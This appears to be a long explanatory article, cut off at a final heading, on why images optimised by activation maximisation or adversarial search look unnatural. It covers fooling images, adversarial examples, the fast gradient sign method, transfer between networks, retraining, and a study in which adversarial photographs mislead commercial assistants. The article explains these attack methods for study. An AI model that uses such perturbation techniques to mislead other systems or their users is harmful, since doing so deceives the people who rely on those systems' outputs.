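# Why images optimised to excite or fool a neural network look unnatural

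## Networks, gradients and images made by optimisation

Activation maximisation is a technique for studying neural networks, the layered programs behind most image recognition. A researcher picks one part of a trained network and repeatedly makes small changes to an image so that this part responds more strongly. Even if the network learned from photographs and the chosen part responds to dogs, the process rarely produces a picture of a dog. The result usually looks like coloured static or scraps of texture repeated across the frame.

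Adversarial examples seem to be closely related to these images. An adversarial example is an ordinary photograph altered so slightly that people see no difference, but the network now gives it the wrong label. In 2014 three researchers at Google proposed a single cause for both phenomena, and there have been competing explanations ever since.

### Images, units and scores

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. The lecture slides of Stanford's computer vision course CS231n (2025) use a colour picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the list has 3,072 numbers, which a classifier turns into ten scores, one for each class it can assign. Networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 labelled classes, take larger pictures. At 227 by 227 pixels, the list has 154,587 numbers. Each possible image is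 a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Photographs fill only a tiny part of that space, and almost all the rest is static.

Layers of neurons connect the pixels to the scores. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. In most vision networks it then applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that changes negative numbers to zero and keeps positive ones the same. The result is the neuron's activation. Many layers apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, producing a grid of activations called a channel. A "unit" can be a single neuron, a channel or one of the final class outputs.

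Those final outputs are raw scores, or logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Logits of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "frog" become 67%, 24% and 9%. If the dog and frog logits fall to −1 and −2, the probability of "cat" rises to 94%, even though the cat logit has not changed. Anyone who wants an image of a cat therefore has a reason to maximise the cat logit rather than the probability.

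### The input gradient

In a small example, an image has three pixels, with values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and a unit has weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.1. The weighted sum plus the constant is 0.2, which is positive, so ReLU does not change it. Raising the first pixel by 0.01 raises the activation by 0.02. The same increase in the second pixel lowers the activation by 0.01, and in the third it raises the activation by 0.005. The rates of change (2, −1, 0.5) make up the input gradient, which gives the effect of a slight change in each pixel.

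This unit's gradient equals its weights when the sum is positive. When the sum is negative, the activation is zero and slight changes to the image don't affect it, so every entry of the gradient is zero. In a network with many layers, the gradient depends on the image in a more complicated way but still takes little computation. Backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust the weights during training, also gives the effect of every pixel in one backward pass.

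Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) explained in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that a class score is a highly non-linear function of the image, but near a given image it can be approximated by a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The weights are the input gradient. Local linearity means that this approximation is good. In a ReLU network, the approximation is exact as long as no ReLU switches on or off, because the whole network then computes a single linear function plus a constant. The images that share one such function form a linear region. How far an image can be changed before the approximation fails has to be measured, and much of the later argument depends on that distance.

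### Following the gradient uphill

Activation maximisation repeats one update:

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

Here x is the image, a is the activation of the chosen unit, ∂a/∂x is the input gradient and η is the step size. With a step size of 0.1, the three-pixel image becomes (0.4, 0.4, 0.85), and the activation rises from 0.2 to 0.725. On a real network, the loop starts from an image of random noise. The program runs the image through the network to get the activation, runs backpropagation to get the gradient, adds a small multiple of the gradient to the pixels, and repeats with the new image. It ends when the activation has almost stopped rising. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

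The activation of the three-pixel unit grows without end as the pixel values grow, so the search might never stop without a limit. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, who named activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), rescaled the image after every step so that the overall size of its pixel values matched the dataset average. With this limit, the image that most excites a first-layer unit is just the unit's own weights, drawn as a picture. The second and third layers were more interesting because nobody could read their weights directly.

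Erhan and colleagues used small networks that learned from unlabelled images, either handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels or patches of natural scenes of 12 by 12. They ran the search from nine different noise images for each unit. Most runs ended in roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because a third-layer unit could easily have had many separate peaks. Some patterns looked like pseudo-digits, others like corners or gratings. On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the runs no longer ended in similar patterns, and the researchers doubted that the method would work on large images without changes. They also noticed that images sampled from one of their networks resembled the training data, while the optimised ones looked more like parts of images.

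Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a network trained on ImageNet. They maximised the logit of a class minus a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared pixel values, starting from a blank image, which for their network meant the average of the training photographs. Maximising the softmax probability instead gave less distinct pictures, presumably because the search could succeed by pushing the other classes down. *Feature Visualization* (2017), in the online journal Distill, also reports that logits give better images, but notes that softmax may just be harder to optimise through. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), list recognisable pieces in the Simonyan images, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, and remark that features such as the ears recur throughout a single image.

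A penalty like this one is a regulariser, which is anything that steers the optimised image towards properties the researcher wants. With a weaker regulariser, the pieces break down. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, called the typical results a collection of "hacks": extreme pixel values, patterns that alternate sharply over a few pixels, and copies of common motifs with no overall structure. *Feature Visualization* reports that careful tuning of the step size does not remove the noise, although a long enough run usually also produces some of what the unit detects.

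### How large is a change?

Adversarial examples depend on changes that people cannot see, so researchers need a way to measure the size of a change. The two most common measures are L2 and L-infinity. The L2 size is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single pixel. The step above changed the three pixels by 0.2, −0.1 and 0.05, so its L2 size is 0.23 and its L-infinity size is 0.2. A change of 0.2 in all three pixels has the same L-infinity size, but its L2 size is 0.35.

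The difference between L-infinity and L2 size hardly matters for three pixels, but it matters a great deal for an image made of 154,587 numbers. Changing every number by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, gives an L-infinity size of 0.004 and an L2 size of about 1.5. Changing just two of the numbers from 0 to 1 gives a slightly smaller L2 size of 1.4.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, added random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel to a picture of a handwritten 4. It was still a 4, but the noise had an L2 size of 4.8, and the dataset contains a 4 and a 9 that are only 2.83 apart in L2 distance. By the L-infinity measure, the noise was at most 0.3, while digits with different labels were at least 0.76 apart (he left out the 1s, many of which look like 7s). Neither measure tracks human perception very well, but an L-infinity limit stops anyone from drawing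 a new digit by concentrating the whole change in a few pixels.

### Adversarial examples

Christian Szegedy and six colleagues, including Erhan, described adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They started with a photograph that the network classified correctly, chose a wrong class, and searched for the smallest change, measured by L2 norm, that would make the network assign that class. They kept every pixel within its valid range. Battista Biggio and colleagues had published gradient-based attacks slightly earlier that year.

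*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) summarises the odd findings. The search succeeded reliably, and on ImageNet people could not tell the altered pictures from the originals. The same altered picture often fooled other networks, including ones with a different design or ones trained on different images. This tendency, now known as transfer, suggests that the errors were not accidents of one training run, since a second network would then have no reason to share them. Simple classifiers with no hidden layers had the same weakness, so depth was not the cause.

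Later work often sets a fixed limit on the size of the change instead of searching for the smallest one. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy limited the L-infinity size, which is the largest change to any pixel value, reasoning that a classifier should not react to differences finer than the image file can store. OpenAI describes the usual method as starting with a picture of an aeroplane, finding the direction in which the probability of "cat" increases, and changing the picture slightly in that direction.

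### One loop, three uses

That push is the update from activation maximisation, with the output for "cat" as the unit. Researchers also use it to make fooling images, which people cannot recognise but a network assigns to some class with high confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy call these rubbish-class examples. Nguyen and colleagues made many of theirs with an evolutionary algorithm and others by gradient ascent. For the latter, they started from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise and followed the gradient until the network's confidence reached 99.99%.

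| | Starting image | Limit | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | A photograph the network classifies correctly | The total change must stay very small | A wrong label on a picture people still read correctly |
| Fooling image | Noise, or a blank or average image | None on the distance from the start | High confidence in a class where people recognise nothing |
| Feature visualisation | Noise, or a blank or average image | None on the distance from the start, but usually a regulariser | A picture that shows people what a unit responds to |

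The distinction between the last two rows is small. Nguyen and colleagues made their fooling images with a gradient method that Simonyan and colleagues had used for visualisations, with minor changes. They note that the earlier group wanted recognisable pictures of each class, while they wanted high confidence.

The meaning of "adversarial example" has also broadened. Goodfellow, who coined the term while helping to write the 2013 paper, now prefers to apply it to any input designed to cause a mistake, however large the change. That would include fooling images. The original, narrower meaning is more useful for comparing adversarial examples with fooling images, because it covers only small changes to a photograph, whereas fooling images are far from any photograph.

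### Why does the maximum look unlike any photograph?

Many of the units clearly respond to something meaningful, so the static needs another explanation. Yosinski and colleagues watched one channel of an ImageNet network while people moved about in front of a webcam. It responded to human and animal faces across changes of scale, pose and lighting, even though the network had never been given a label for "face". Yet when a search is free to choose any image that excites such a unit, it produces static rather than a natural-looking face.

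Researchers have offered four main explanations. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argue that networks behave almost linearly, so many tiny pixel changes that all push the activation in the same direction add up to a very large response. A second explanation is that the classifier has only learned to tell classes apart, so nothing in the search keeps the image close to the training photographs. Other researchers regard the patterns as real information that predicts the class in actual photographs, although people cannot see it. The fourth explanation is that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and an optimised image accumulates the false signals they add to one another.

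## What fooling images and adversarial examples have in common

Fooling images and adversarial examples could plausibly share a single cause only if they behave alike. The fullest early evidence on fooling images comes from the 2014 experiments of Nguyen and colleagues. Researchers stopped using those networks long ago, so the numbers are only of historical interest, but later studies have repeated the same tests.

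### Evolving images that fool a classifier

Nguyen and colleagues used two networks. LeNet, a small network trained on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, misclassified fewer than 1% of test digits. AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, had an incorrect top prediction for 42.6% of test photographs.

Their main method was an evolutionary algorithm, which used no gradients. Such an algorithm makes random changes to a population of images and keeps the ones that score better. The version they chose, MAP-Elites, stored the best image found so far for every class. At each step the program picked a stored image at random, altered a copy and ran it through the network. If the new image scored higher for any class than the image stored there, it replaced that image. An altered copy of a low-scoring starfish image could therefore become the stored image for baseball.

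The researchers stored the images in two ways. In the direct encoding, each pixel's values started as random noise and changed independently. The indirect encoding stored a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small formula that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Passing the horizontal position through a bell-shaped curve makes the picture symmetrical from left to right, and passing the vertical position through a sine wave makes a pattern repeat from top to bottom. One change to the formula can alter the whole picture. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had already bred recognisable pictures with CPPNs by selecting the ones they liked, and AlexNet often gave these pictures labels close to the breeders'. Nguyen and colleagues hoped that their search would produce recognisable images too.

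On MNIST, the direct encoding took fewer than 50 generations to produce images that LeNet classified as each of the digits with 99.99% confidence, but people saw only static. The CPPN images reached the same confidence after a few generations. They had more strokes and bars but still did not look like digits. Images for "1" did tend to contain vertical bars, and images for "2" a horizontal bar in the lower half.

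The ImageNet network was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, the direct encoding had a median confidence of 21.59% across the 1,000 classes, although 45 classes reached at least 99%. The CPPN encoding reached a median of 88.11% in only 5,000 generations. Its worst results were for cats and dogs, which make up well over a hundred of the classes. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the network was harder to fool on these classes because it had seen so many cats and dogs. They also suggested that an image with some features of one breed raises the scores of similar breeds, and softmax then splits the probability among them.

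Gradient ascent, the third method, searches the same space of all possible pixel values as the direct encoding, and it quickly reached 99.99% confidence on AlexNet. The direct encoding's low median therefore came from a weak search, not from a shortage of static that AlexNet classifies with high confidence. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, confirmed this by rerunning the direct encoding on AlexNet. Their median was 25.89% with the original number of attempts and 99.91% with about six times as many.

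### Confidence

The evolved images' median confidence of 88% is about what AlexNet gives to real photographs that it classifies correctly, so no one could pick them out from the confidence score alone. Nguyen and colleagues ran all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs through the network and found a median confidence of 60.3% overall, 86.7% for the photographs it got right and 33.7% for those it got wrong.

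However, when Yosinski and colleagues pointed a webcam at scenes containing none of AlexNet's 1,000 classes, the network gave no class a high probability, although the probabilities fluctuated with the camera's noise. A search therefore seems necessary to find meaningless images that the network classifies with high confidence.

Networks can be as confident about adversarial examples as about fooling images, depending on when the search stops. Szegedy and colleagues stopped at the smallest change that fooled the network, so their images lie close to the border between two classes. The searches for fooling images continued in order to raise the network's confidence as far as possible.

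### Fine texture

Yosinski and colleagues linked the two kinds of image by noting that the "hacks" they saw in optimised images can also make a network misclassify a photograph when added too faintly for people to notice. *Feature Visualization* places visualisation methods on a spectrum from photographs in the dataset to unconstrained optimisation, where "we end up with adversarial examples".

Some of the shared texture may come from how the gradient passes back through the network. Many vision networks shrink the image as they process it, either by skipping positions when they apply their filters (strided convolution) or by merging neighbouring activations (pooling). *Feature Visualization* shows that both operations leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. It calls this an important part of the cause but says the rest is unclear.

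Yosinski and colleagues proposed another mechanism. In the first layer of their networks, the filters for the coarsest edges had an average activation of 90 on real photographs, while those for the finest edges averaged only 5.4. To use both, the second layer would probably need larger weights on the fine filters. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by those same weights on its way back to the pixels, so each step would change fine detail more than coarse shapes. The researchers called this explanation tentative and had not tested it.

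The CPPN images were made without gradients, so neither mechanism can explain them. They consist of broad, regular shapes, and AlexNet's confidence scores for them were as high as for photographs. Fine static is therefore typical of images made by changing pixels one by one, but an image can fool a network without it.

Repetition is common in both the CPPN images and those made by gradient ascent. CPPNs tend to produce repeated patterns anyway, so Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand to test whether they affected the network's confidence. In many images the confidence fell slightly. The extra copies had therefore raised it, even though a photograph rarely contains, for example, many pairs of fox ears. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the network relied on small and medium-sized features and very little on how the parts of an object fit together.

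### Transfer

To test whether fooling images transfer between networks, Nguyen and colleagues trained two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights. On average, 64.4% of the images evolved for one network got the same top label from the other. Only 6.1% of the images got confidence scores above 99% from both networks, and almost all the images that kept their label scored higher on the network they had evolved for. On MNIST, 46% of the images kept their label.

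The rate was lower between networks with different designs. AlexNet's label matched GoogLeNet's for 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, a deeper network, and GoogLeNet's label matched AlexNet's for 17.3% of the images evolved for AlexNet. With 1,000 possible labels, a random guess would match about 0.1% of the time. The search evidently found some patterns that many networks respond to and others that work on only one.

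Nguyen and colleagues also evolved images against three networks at once, using the average of their confidence scores. After 4,000 generations the median was 65.2%, but two of the networks, AlexNet and a close copy of it, could have produced an average of 67% without any contribution from the third, GoogLeNet. The better evidence that images can fool all three is that those for 231 classes reached an average of at least 90%, which requires at least 70% from every network.

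Adversarial examples also transfer between networks, but researchers usually use an easier test for transfer. Szegedy and colleagues counted any mistake by the second network. They tested two small MNIST networks, one with layers of 100 units and the other with layers of 200, and found an error rate of 6.6% in one direction and 20.3% in the other. Random noise of a larger overall size caused no errors in either network.

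Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, ran a larger test with five ImageNet networks and 100 photographs. When they altered the photographs to fool one network, the other networks misclassified between 61% and 95% of them. These attacks needed fairly large changes, averaging about 23 steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. Changes of less than 2 steps still fooled the original network but transferred poorly to the others.

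When Liu and colleagues aimed for a particular wrong label, however, the second network almost never gave that label unless they had made the image against several networks together. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) describes the success rate of targeted transfer as "abysmally lower". Nguyen and colleagues counted only images that received the same label from the second network, and 17% to 21% of their fooling images did so when the two networks had different designs. By that measure, fooling images transfer better than adversarial examples made against a single network. A likely reason is that a fooling image can contain any amount of a pattern and has no underlying photograph to push the second network's output towards another class.

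### Retraining

Training MNIST networks on fooling images did not stop evolutionary search from finding new ones. Nguyen and colleagues put CPPN fooling images into an extra class, trained a new network on the enlarged dataset and ran the search again. On MNIST they did this repeatedly, adding each new batch of fooling images to the extra class. The median confidence the search reached fell to 72.52% for the fourth network, then rose to 97.55% for the fifth. It was 99.15% for the fifteenth, even though about a quarter of that network's training images were fooling images.

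On ImageNet, a single round of retraining cut the median from 88.1% to 11.7%. The extra class held 9,000 images, about seven times as many as a normal class, and without this imbalance the retraining did not prevent fooling. Nguyen and colleagues then gave the retrained network 70 recognisable pictures from PicBreeder, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class. It had apparently learned the general look of CPPN pictures, which are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. The fall to 11.7% is therefore good evidence that a network can learn to spot one style of picture, but weak evidence about static or any other kind of fooling image.

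Szegedy and colleagues had tried something similar with adversarial examples on MNIST, continually replacing old examples with new ones during training. The error rate on ordinary test digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a similar network trained without adversarial examples. This improvement in accuracy does not show that the network had become harder to fool. Later work on robust training developed the idea of making new attacks throughout training.

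### Distance and diversity

Fooling images and adversarial examples differ most clearly in their distance from real photographs. The adversarial examples that Szegedy and colleagues made for AlexNet differed from the originals by an average of 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two brightness steps. In a diagram by Nguyen and colleagues, adversarial examples lie just across a class boundary from a photograph, while fooling images lie deep inside a class region but far from any of its photographs. They suspected that a network trained only to separate classes gives each class much more space than its photographs fill. The diagram illustrates this idea and is not based on measurements.

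They had also expected much less variety. If an invisible change can switch a label, evolution could have produced nearly identical pictures for all 1,000 classes. MAP-Elites made this more likely, because it bred the champions of different classes from one another. Instead, the pictures differed greatly between classes. Closely related classes did share a design, with one kind of image for three types of lizard and another for three types of small, fluffy dog. But separate runs produced different designs for the same lizards, so each class seems to have many patterns that can produce its label.

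Adversarial examples differ from one another only because they start from different photographs. In one set by Szegedy and colleagues, AlexNet labelled several unrelated pictures "ostrich" after changes that are hard to see. Such changes are enough to alter a label, yet a search that started without a photograph produced visible patterns that differ from class to class.

### Visible traces of the class

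Many CPPN images make some sense to people who know the label. Nguyen and colleagues pointed to the blue and orange of a starfish in water, the red stitching of a baseball and the grid of buttons on a remote control. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested this by showing people 48 of the images, each with the network's label and a label from another image. People picked the network's label 74% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They also did better than chance at matching eight images of evolved static to their labels.

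Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and thought the agreement was much weaker than it appeared. When people had all 48 labels to choose from, they agreed with the network on only about 10% of the images. Chance was 2%, and people did no better than that on 21 of the images. A few others, such as one of a chain-link fence, looked like what they were meant to be.

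The choice of wrong answers also had a large effect on how often people agreed with the network. AlexNet labelled one picture of a glowing orange curve "volcano", and Dujmović and colleagues offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives. When all four options fitted the colours or shapes in the picture, as these did, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. When the alternatives were random, they agreed 49.8% of the time. People were apparently using colour and outline to rule out bad answers, whereas the network had picked one class out of 1,000 with more than 99% confidence.

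Dujmović and colleagues then generated their own static images to fool AlexNet and a newer network, ResNet-18. People could not match any of them to its class at a rate above chance. Choosing images that fooled many networks did not help. On 20 images where any two of ten networks agreed more than 90% of the time, a person and a network agreed only about 10% of the time when the alternatives were plausible.

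Many CPPN images do contain these traces, but they are slight, and static can have none. In an adversarial photograph, people can usually see the original class plainly but hardly any sign of the class the network assigned. Altered digits are a partial exception. Zhou and Firestone found that people could often guess which wrong digit a network had assigned, although some of the alterations covered up to 14% of the pixels.

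### Tests on newer models

Gupta and colleagues repeated the 2014 searches on AlexNet and two newer networks, ResNet-50 (a convolutional network from 2015) and ViT-B/16 (a transformer from 2020 that divides an image into patches and compares them). They also tried a simpler method of their own, SPOOF. It starts with a black image, sets one colour value of a random pixel to a random number, and keeps the change only if it raises the network's confidence in the target class. It makes 50,000 attempts for each class. The table gives the median confidence over all 1,000 classes.

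| Network | Direct encoding, 2014 settings | Direct encoding, longer search | CPPN, 2014 settings | CPPN, longer search | SPOOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25.89% | 99.91% | 90.81% | 99.15% | 96.85% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.67% | 79.51% | 51.62% | 81.82% | 98.02% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.08% | 99.49% | 79.48% | 92.41% | 99.61% |

The effect clearly persists, and ViT-B/16, the most modern of the three designs, was the easiest to fool with static, even with the short search that had mostly failed on AlexNet. The SPOOF images are even stranger, since the method typically changed only 1% to 4% of the pixels and left the rest black. The medians don't show that a fair number of classes were hard to imitate on AlexNet and ResNet-50, where the mean confidence for SPOOF was 75% and 80%. On ViT-B/16 the mean was 99%.

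Retraining clearly worked in only one case. After Gupta and colleagues added a fooling class, the median confidence for the direct encoding on ResNet-50 fell from 79.51% to 2.60%. It stayed at 60% or higher for every other combination of network and method, although SPOOF was allowed three times as many attempts as before. Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole new network in 2014. That may be why the CPPN images still reached 84% on the retrained AlexNet, compared with 11.7% in the earlier study.

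All three networks are old by 2026 standards, and they can only choose from a fixed list of classes. Vision-language models, which handle images and text together, have had less testing of this kind. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, 2023) attacked CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. A single image that people found unrecognisable, or unrelated to the captions, could score highly for many very different captions. Images optimised for a few captions also scored highly for many others with related meanings.

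For the assistants that people talk to, the evidence on adversarial examples is stronger. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered photographs to fool public CLIP models, and the same photographs also misled commercial systems including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3. They measured success rates for some of the attacks, and these ranged from 22% to 100%.

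The closest test of how models respond to meaningless images used blank ones. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, asked nine open vision-language models questions about pictures they had blanked out. The Qwen3-VL models declined to answer in 93% to 98% of cases, but Pixtral-12B committed to an answer in 72%. Some models can evidently recognise when an image is blank. But a blank image is a much easier test than a fooling image, because it hasn't been optimised to fool the model.

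## The view that local linearity explains both

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are too linear, and that linearity in a space with many thousands of dimensions is enough to produce both adversarial examples and fooling images. After Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in 2013, a common guess had been that deep networks are too non-linear. On that view, a function that bends sharply enough could give a photograph and a nearly identical image different labels, especially if the network had overfitted its training data.

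### How tiny changes add up

The argument starts with a single unit that has no hidden layers beneath it, so its output is the weighted sum w · x. Adding a change η to the image gives

w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

The output therefore moves by w · η, which is each pixel's change multiplied by its weight, summed over all the pixels. Suppose no pixel value may change by more than ε. The largest increase comes from raising a value by ε wherever its weight is positive and lowering it by ε wherever its weight is negative, or η = ε · sign(w). Every pixel then adds ε times the size of its weight. With n inputs and a mean absolute weight of m, the total is

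w · η = ε · m · n

The L-infinity size of the change stays at ε however many pixels the image has, but the effect on the output grows with n.

Many ImageNet networks take images of 224 by 224 pixels, which contain 150,528 numbers. Suppose a linear unit multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. Raising the numbers with positive weights by 1/255 and lowering those with negative weights by 1/255 increases the output by 1/255 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 5.9. If the output is the logit for one of two classes and starts 3 below the other class's logit, which stays fixed, this increase raises the probability of its class from about 5% to about 95%.

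A change of the same size with random signs typically moves the output by only about 0.015, because its contributions mostly cancel and their total grows with the square root of n, which is 388 here. The two changes have the same L-infinity and L2 sizes, but the adversarial one has 388 times the effect. This would explain why adversarial changes fooled the networks of Szegedy and colleagues when larger random noise did not. Goodfellow and colleagues call the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message in an ordinary picture. The unit responds to the signal that matches its weights, even if other signals in the image are far stronger.

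The same direction also produces a fooling image. Starting from plain grey, with every value at 0.5, a step of 0.5 along sign(w) moves every value to 0 or 1 and raises the output by about 753. The pattern that was invisible on a photograph is now the whole image, and it shows the sign of each weight. If the signs vary irregularly from pixel to pixel, the image looks like coloured static. No image with valid pixel values, not even a perfect photograph of whatever the unit detects, can excite this unit more, because every pixel already makes its largest possible contribution.

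However, the calculation doesn't depend on how the positive and negative weights are arranged. The output would still rise by 753 if the positive weights formed the outline of a dog, and the optimised image would then show a dog. Linearity explains why an optimised image copies the weights and why the response is so extreme, but not why the weights of a trained network should look like noise.

Images optimised to fool a classifier look unnatural even when the classifier is very simple. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model, which has one weighted sum and no hidden layers, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the digits, but shifting every pixel by 0.25 according to the sign of its weight raised the error rate to 99%. This was the most damaging change possible with shifts of up to 0.25 per pixel, but a person would not readily connect the pattern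 of signs with 3s and 7s.

### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single set of weights connecting the pixels to the output, but it does have an input gradient. Training uses a cost, J, that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. If the network is locally linear, then for a small change η

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η · ∂J/∂x

This is the same problem as before, with the gradient in place of the weights. The most damaging change with no pixel value moving by more than ε is therefore

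η = ε · sign(∂J/∂x)

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. It needs one backward pass through the network, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had run a long search for every image. The method also tests the theory, because in a highly non-linear network the gradient at a photograph would poorly predict the cost some distance away, and a single step would often fail.

On MNIST, with ε at 0.25, the fast gradient sign method made softmax regression (a linear classifier with ten outputs) misclassify 99.9% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Maxout units take the largest of several weighted sums, so they are piecewise linear, like ReLU units. A change of 0.25 per pixel is easy to see, but people can still read the digits because nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or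 blank paper. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% with ε at 0.1. A step of only 0.007 changed GoogLeNet's label for an ImageNet photograph.

Retraining gave further evidence that the direction matters. A maxout network trained on fast gradient sign examples misclassified 17.9% of new ones. Networks trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size still misclassified 86% to 90% of fast gradient sign examples. Random noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed direction, so most noisy images do not train the network to resist the change that causes errors.

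Goodfellow and colleagues trace the linearity to designers' deliberate preference for units that are easy to train. Gradients pass easily through ReLU and maxout units, which makes training faster and more reliable. Even sigmoid units, whose response flattens at both ends, need careful tuning to keep them mostly in the straight middle section. Unlike a purely linear classifier, a network with hidden layers can in principle represent a function that stays flat around every training image and changes only between them, but ordinary training doesn't require it to learn one.

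### Why different networks make the same mistakes

For a linear function, any change to the input that has a positive dot product with the gradient raises the loss, and a large enough change of this kind causes an error, so adversarial examples are not confined to tiny isolated pockets. It would be odd for two separately trained networks to have such pockets in the same places, but under the linear view a second network needs only a roughly similar gradient to make a mistake on the same image.

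Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed that the gradients are similar because networks trained on one task all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. This classifier learns nearly the same weights from different samples of the data, since otherwise it would not generalise to new images. The networks should then misclassify the same images and assign them the same wrong classes.

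"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested this by making adversarial digits against a maxout network and giving them to two simpler models, softmax regression and a radial basis function (RBF) network. An RBF network compares an image with stored templates and gives a high score only when the image is close to one. Softmax regression chose the same wrong class as the maxout network in 84.6% of the cases where both were wrong, and the RBF network did so in 54.3%. Guessing among the nine wrong digits would give about 11%.

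The gap between 84.6% and 54.3% supports the theory, but 54.3% is high for a model that is supposed to be non-linear. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that the RBF network behaves partly linearly, since it also matched softmax regression's choices 53.6% of the time. Alternatively, some digits may be easy to confuse, so almost any two classifiers would tend to make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues accept that their hypothesis does not explain all of the shared errors. It may also fit small problems better than large ones, since targeted attacks rarely transferred between ImageNet networks in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

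Averaging networks gave little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks from different random starts and combined their predictions. An attack designed against the whole group caused errors on 91.1% of digits, and one designed against a single member still caused errors on 87.9%. If each network had its own weaknesses, the other eleven should have corrected the errors of the one under attack.

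The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the fast gradient sign examples, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. Low confidence is what one would want from a classifier facing an unfamiliar image. But an RBF unit also stops responding when a familiar object moves or changes shape, so RBF networks generalise poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deeper models with similar units, but every version that resisted the attacks did badly on its own training data. They concluded that models that are easy to train are also easy to fool.

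### From adversarial example to rubbish

The linear view predicts that an adversarial example will turn into a fooling image as the step size ε grows. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on one handwritten 4, moving it both ways along the fast gradient sign direction and plotting the maxout network's ten logits. The logits followed long, nearly straight lines with a few bends. The network classified the digit correctly only in a narrow range around the original. Outside that range, the wrong labels stayed the same over wide ranges of ε, and the scores became more extreme as the 4 disappeared under the pattern. The plot directly connects the two phenomena, though only for one image and one network.

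Random noise far enough from the data should then fool a network without any search. In an appendix on rubbish-class examples, Goodfellow and colleagues drew every pixel value from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They counted an error whenever a model gave any class a probability above 50%.

| Model | Dataset | Error rate on noise | Average confidence in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
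| Maxout network, softmax output | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network, separate yes-or-no output for each class | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0% | None |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

The results for softmax regression show that fooling images do not depend on depth, and the RBF network behaved as the theory predicts. But the labels were very unevenly spread. Of the maxout network's errors on MNIST, 45.3% were labelled 5 and none were labelled 8. The CIFAR-10 network labelled about half of its errors "frog" and none of them "airplane" or "ship". Goodfellow and colleagues targeted a chosen class by taking one gradient step from the noise towards it. A single attempt succeeded 75.3% of the time on average across the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Airplanes were the hardest, at 24.7%, but repeating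 a failed attempt takes almost no computation.

They therefore called the evolutionary searches of Nguyen and colleagues "overkill", or perhaps necessary only on ImageNet, and attributed the rich geometric patterns in the evolved images to the search method. Longer searches by Gupta and colleagues confirmed that static alone can fool a network. The exception for ImageNet was necessary because the original evolutionary search for static had mostly failed there. The search method can't fully explain the patterns, because it doesn't determine which colours and shapes end up with which class.

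With retraining, a maxout network could learn to make no errors on this kind of noise without losing accuracy on digits, but noise altered by one fast gradient sign step still fooled it.

### Extending the argument to feature visualisation

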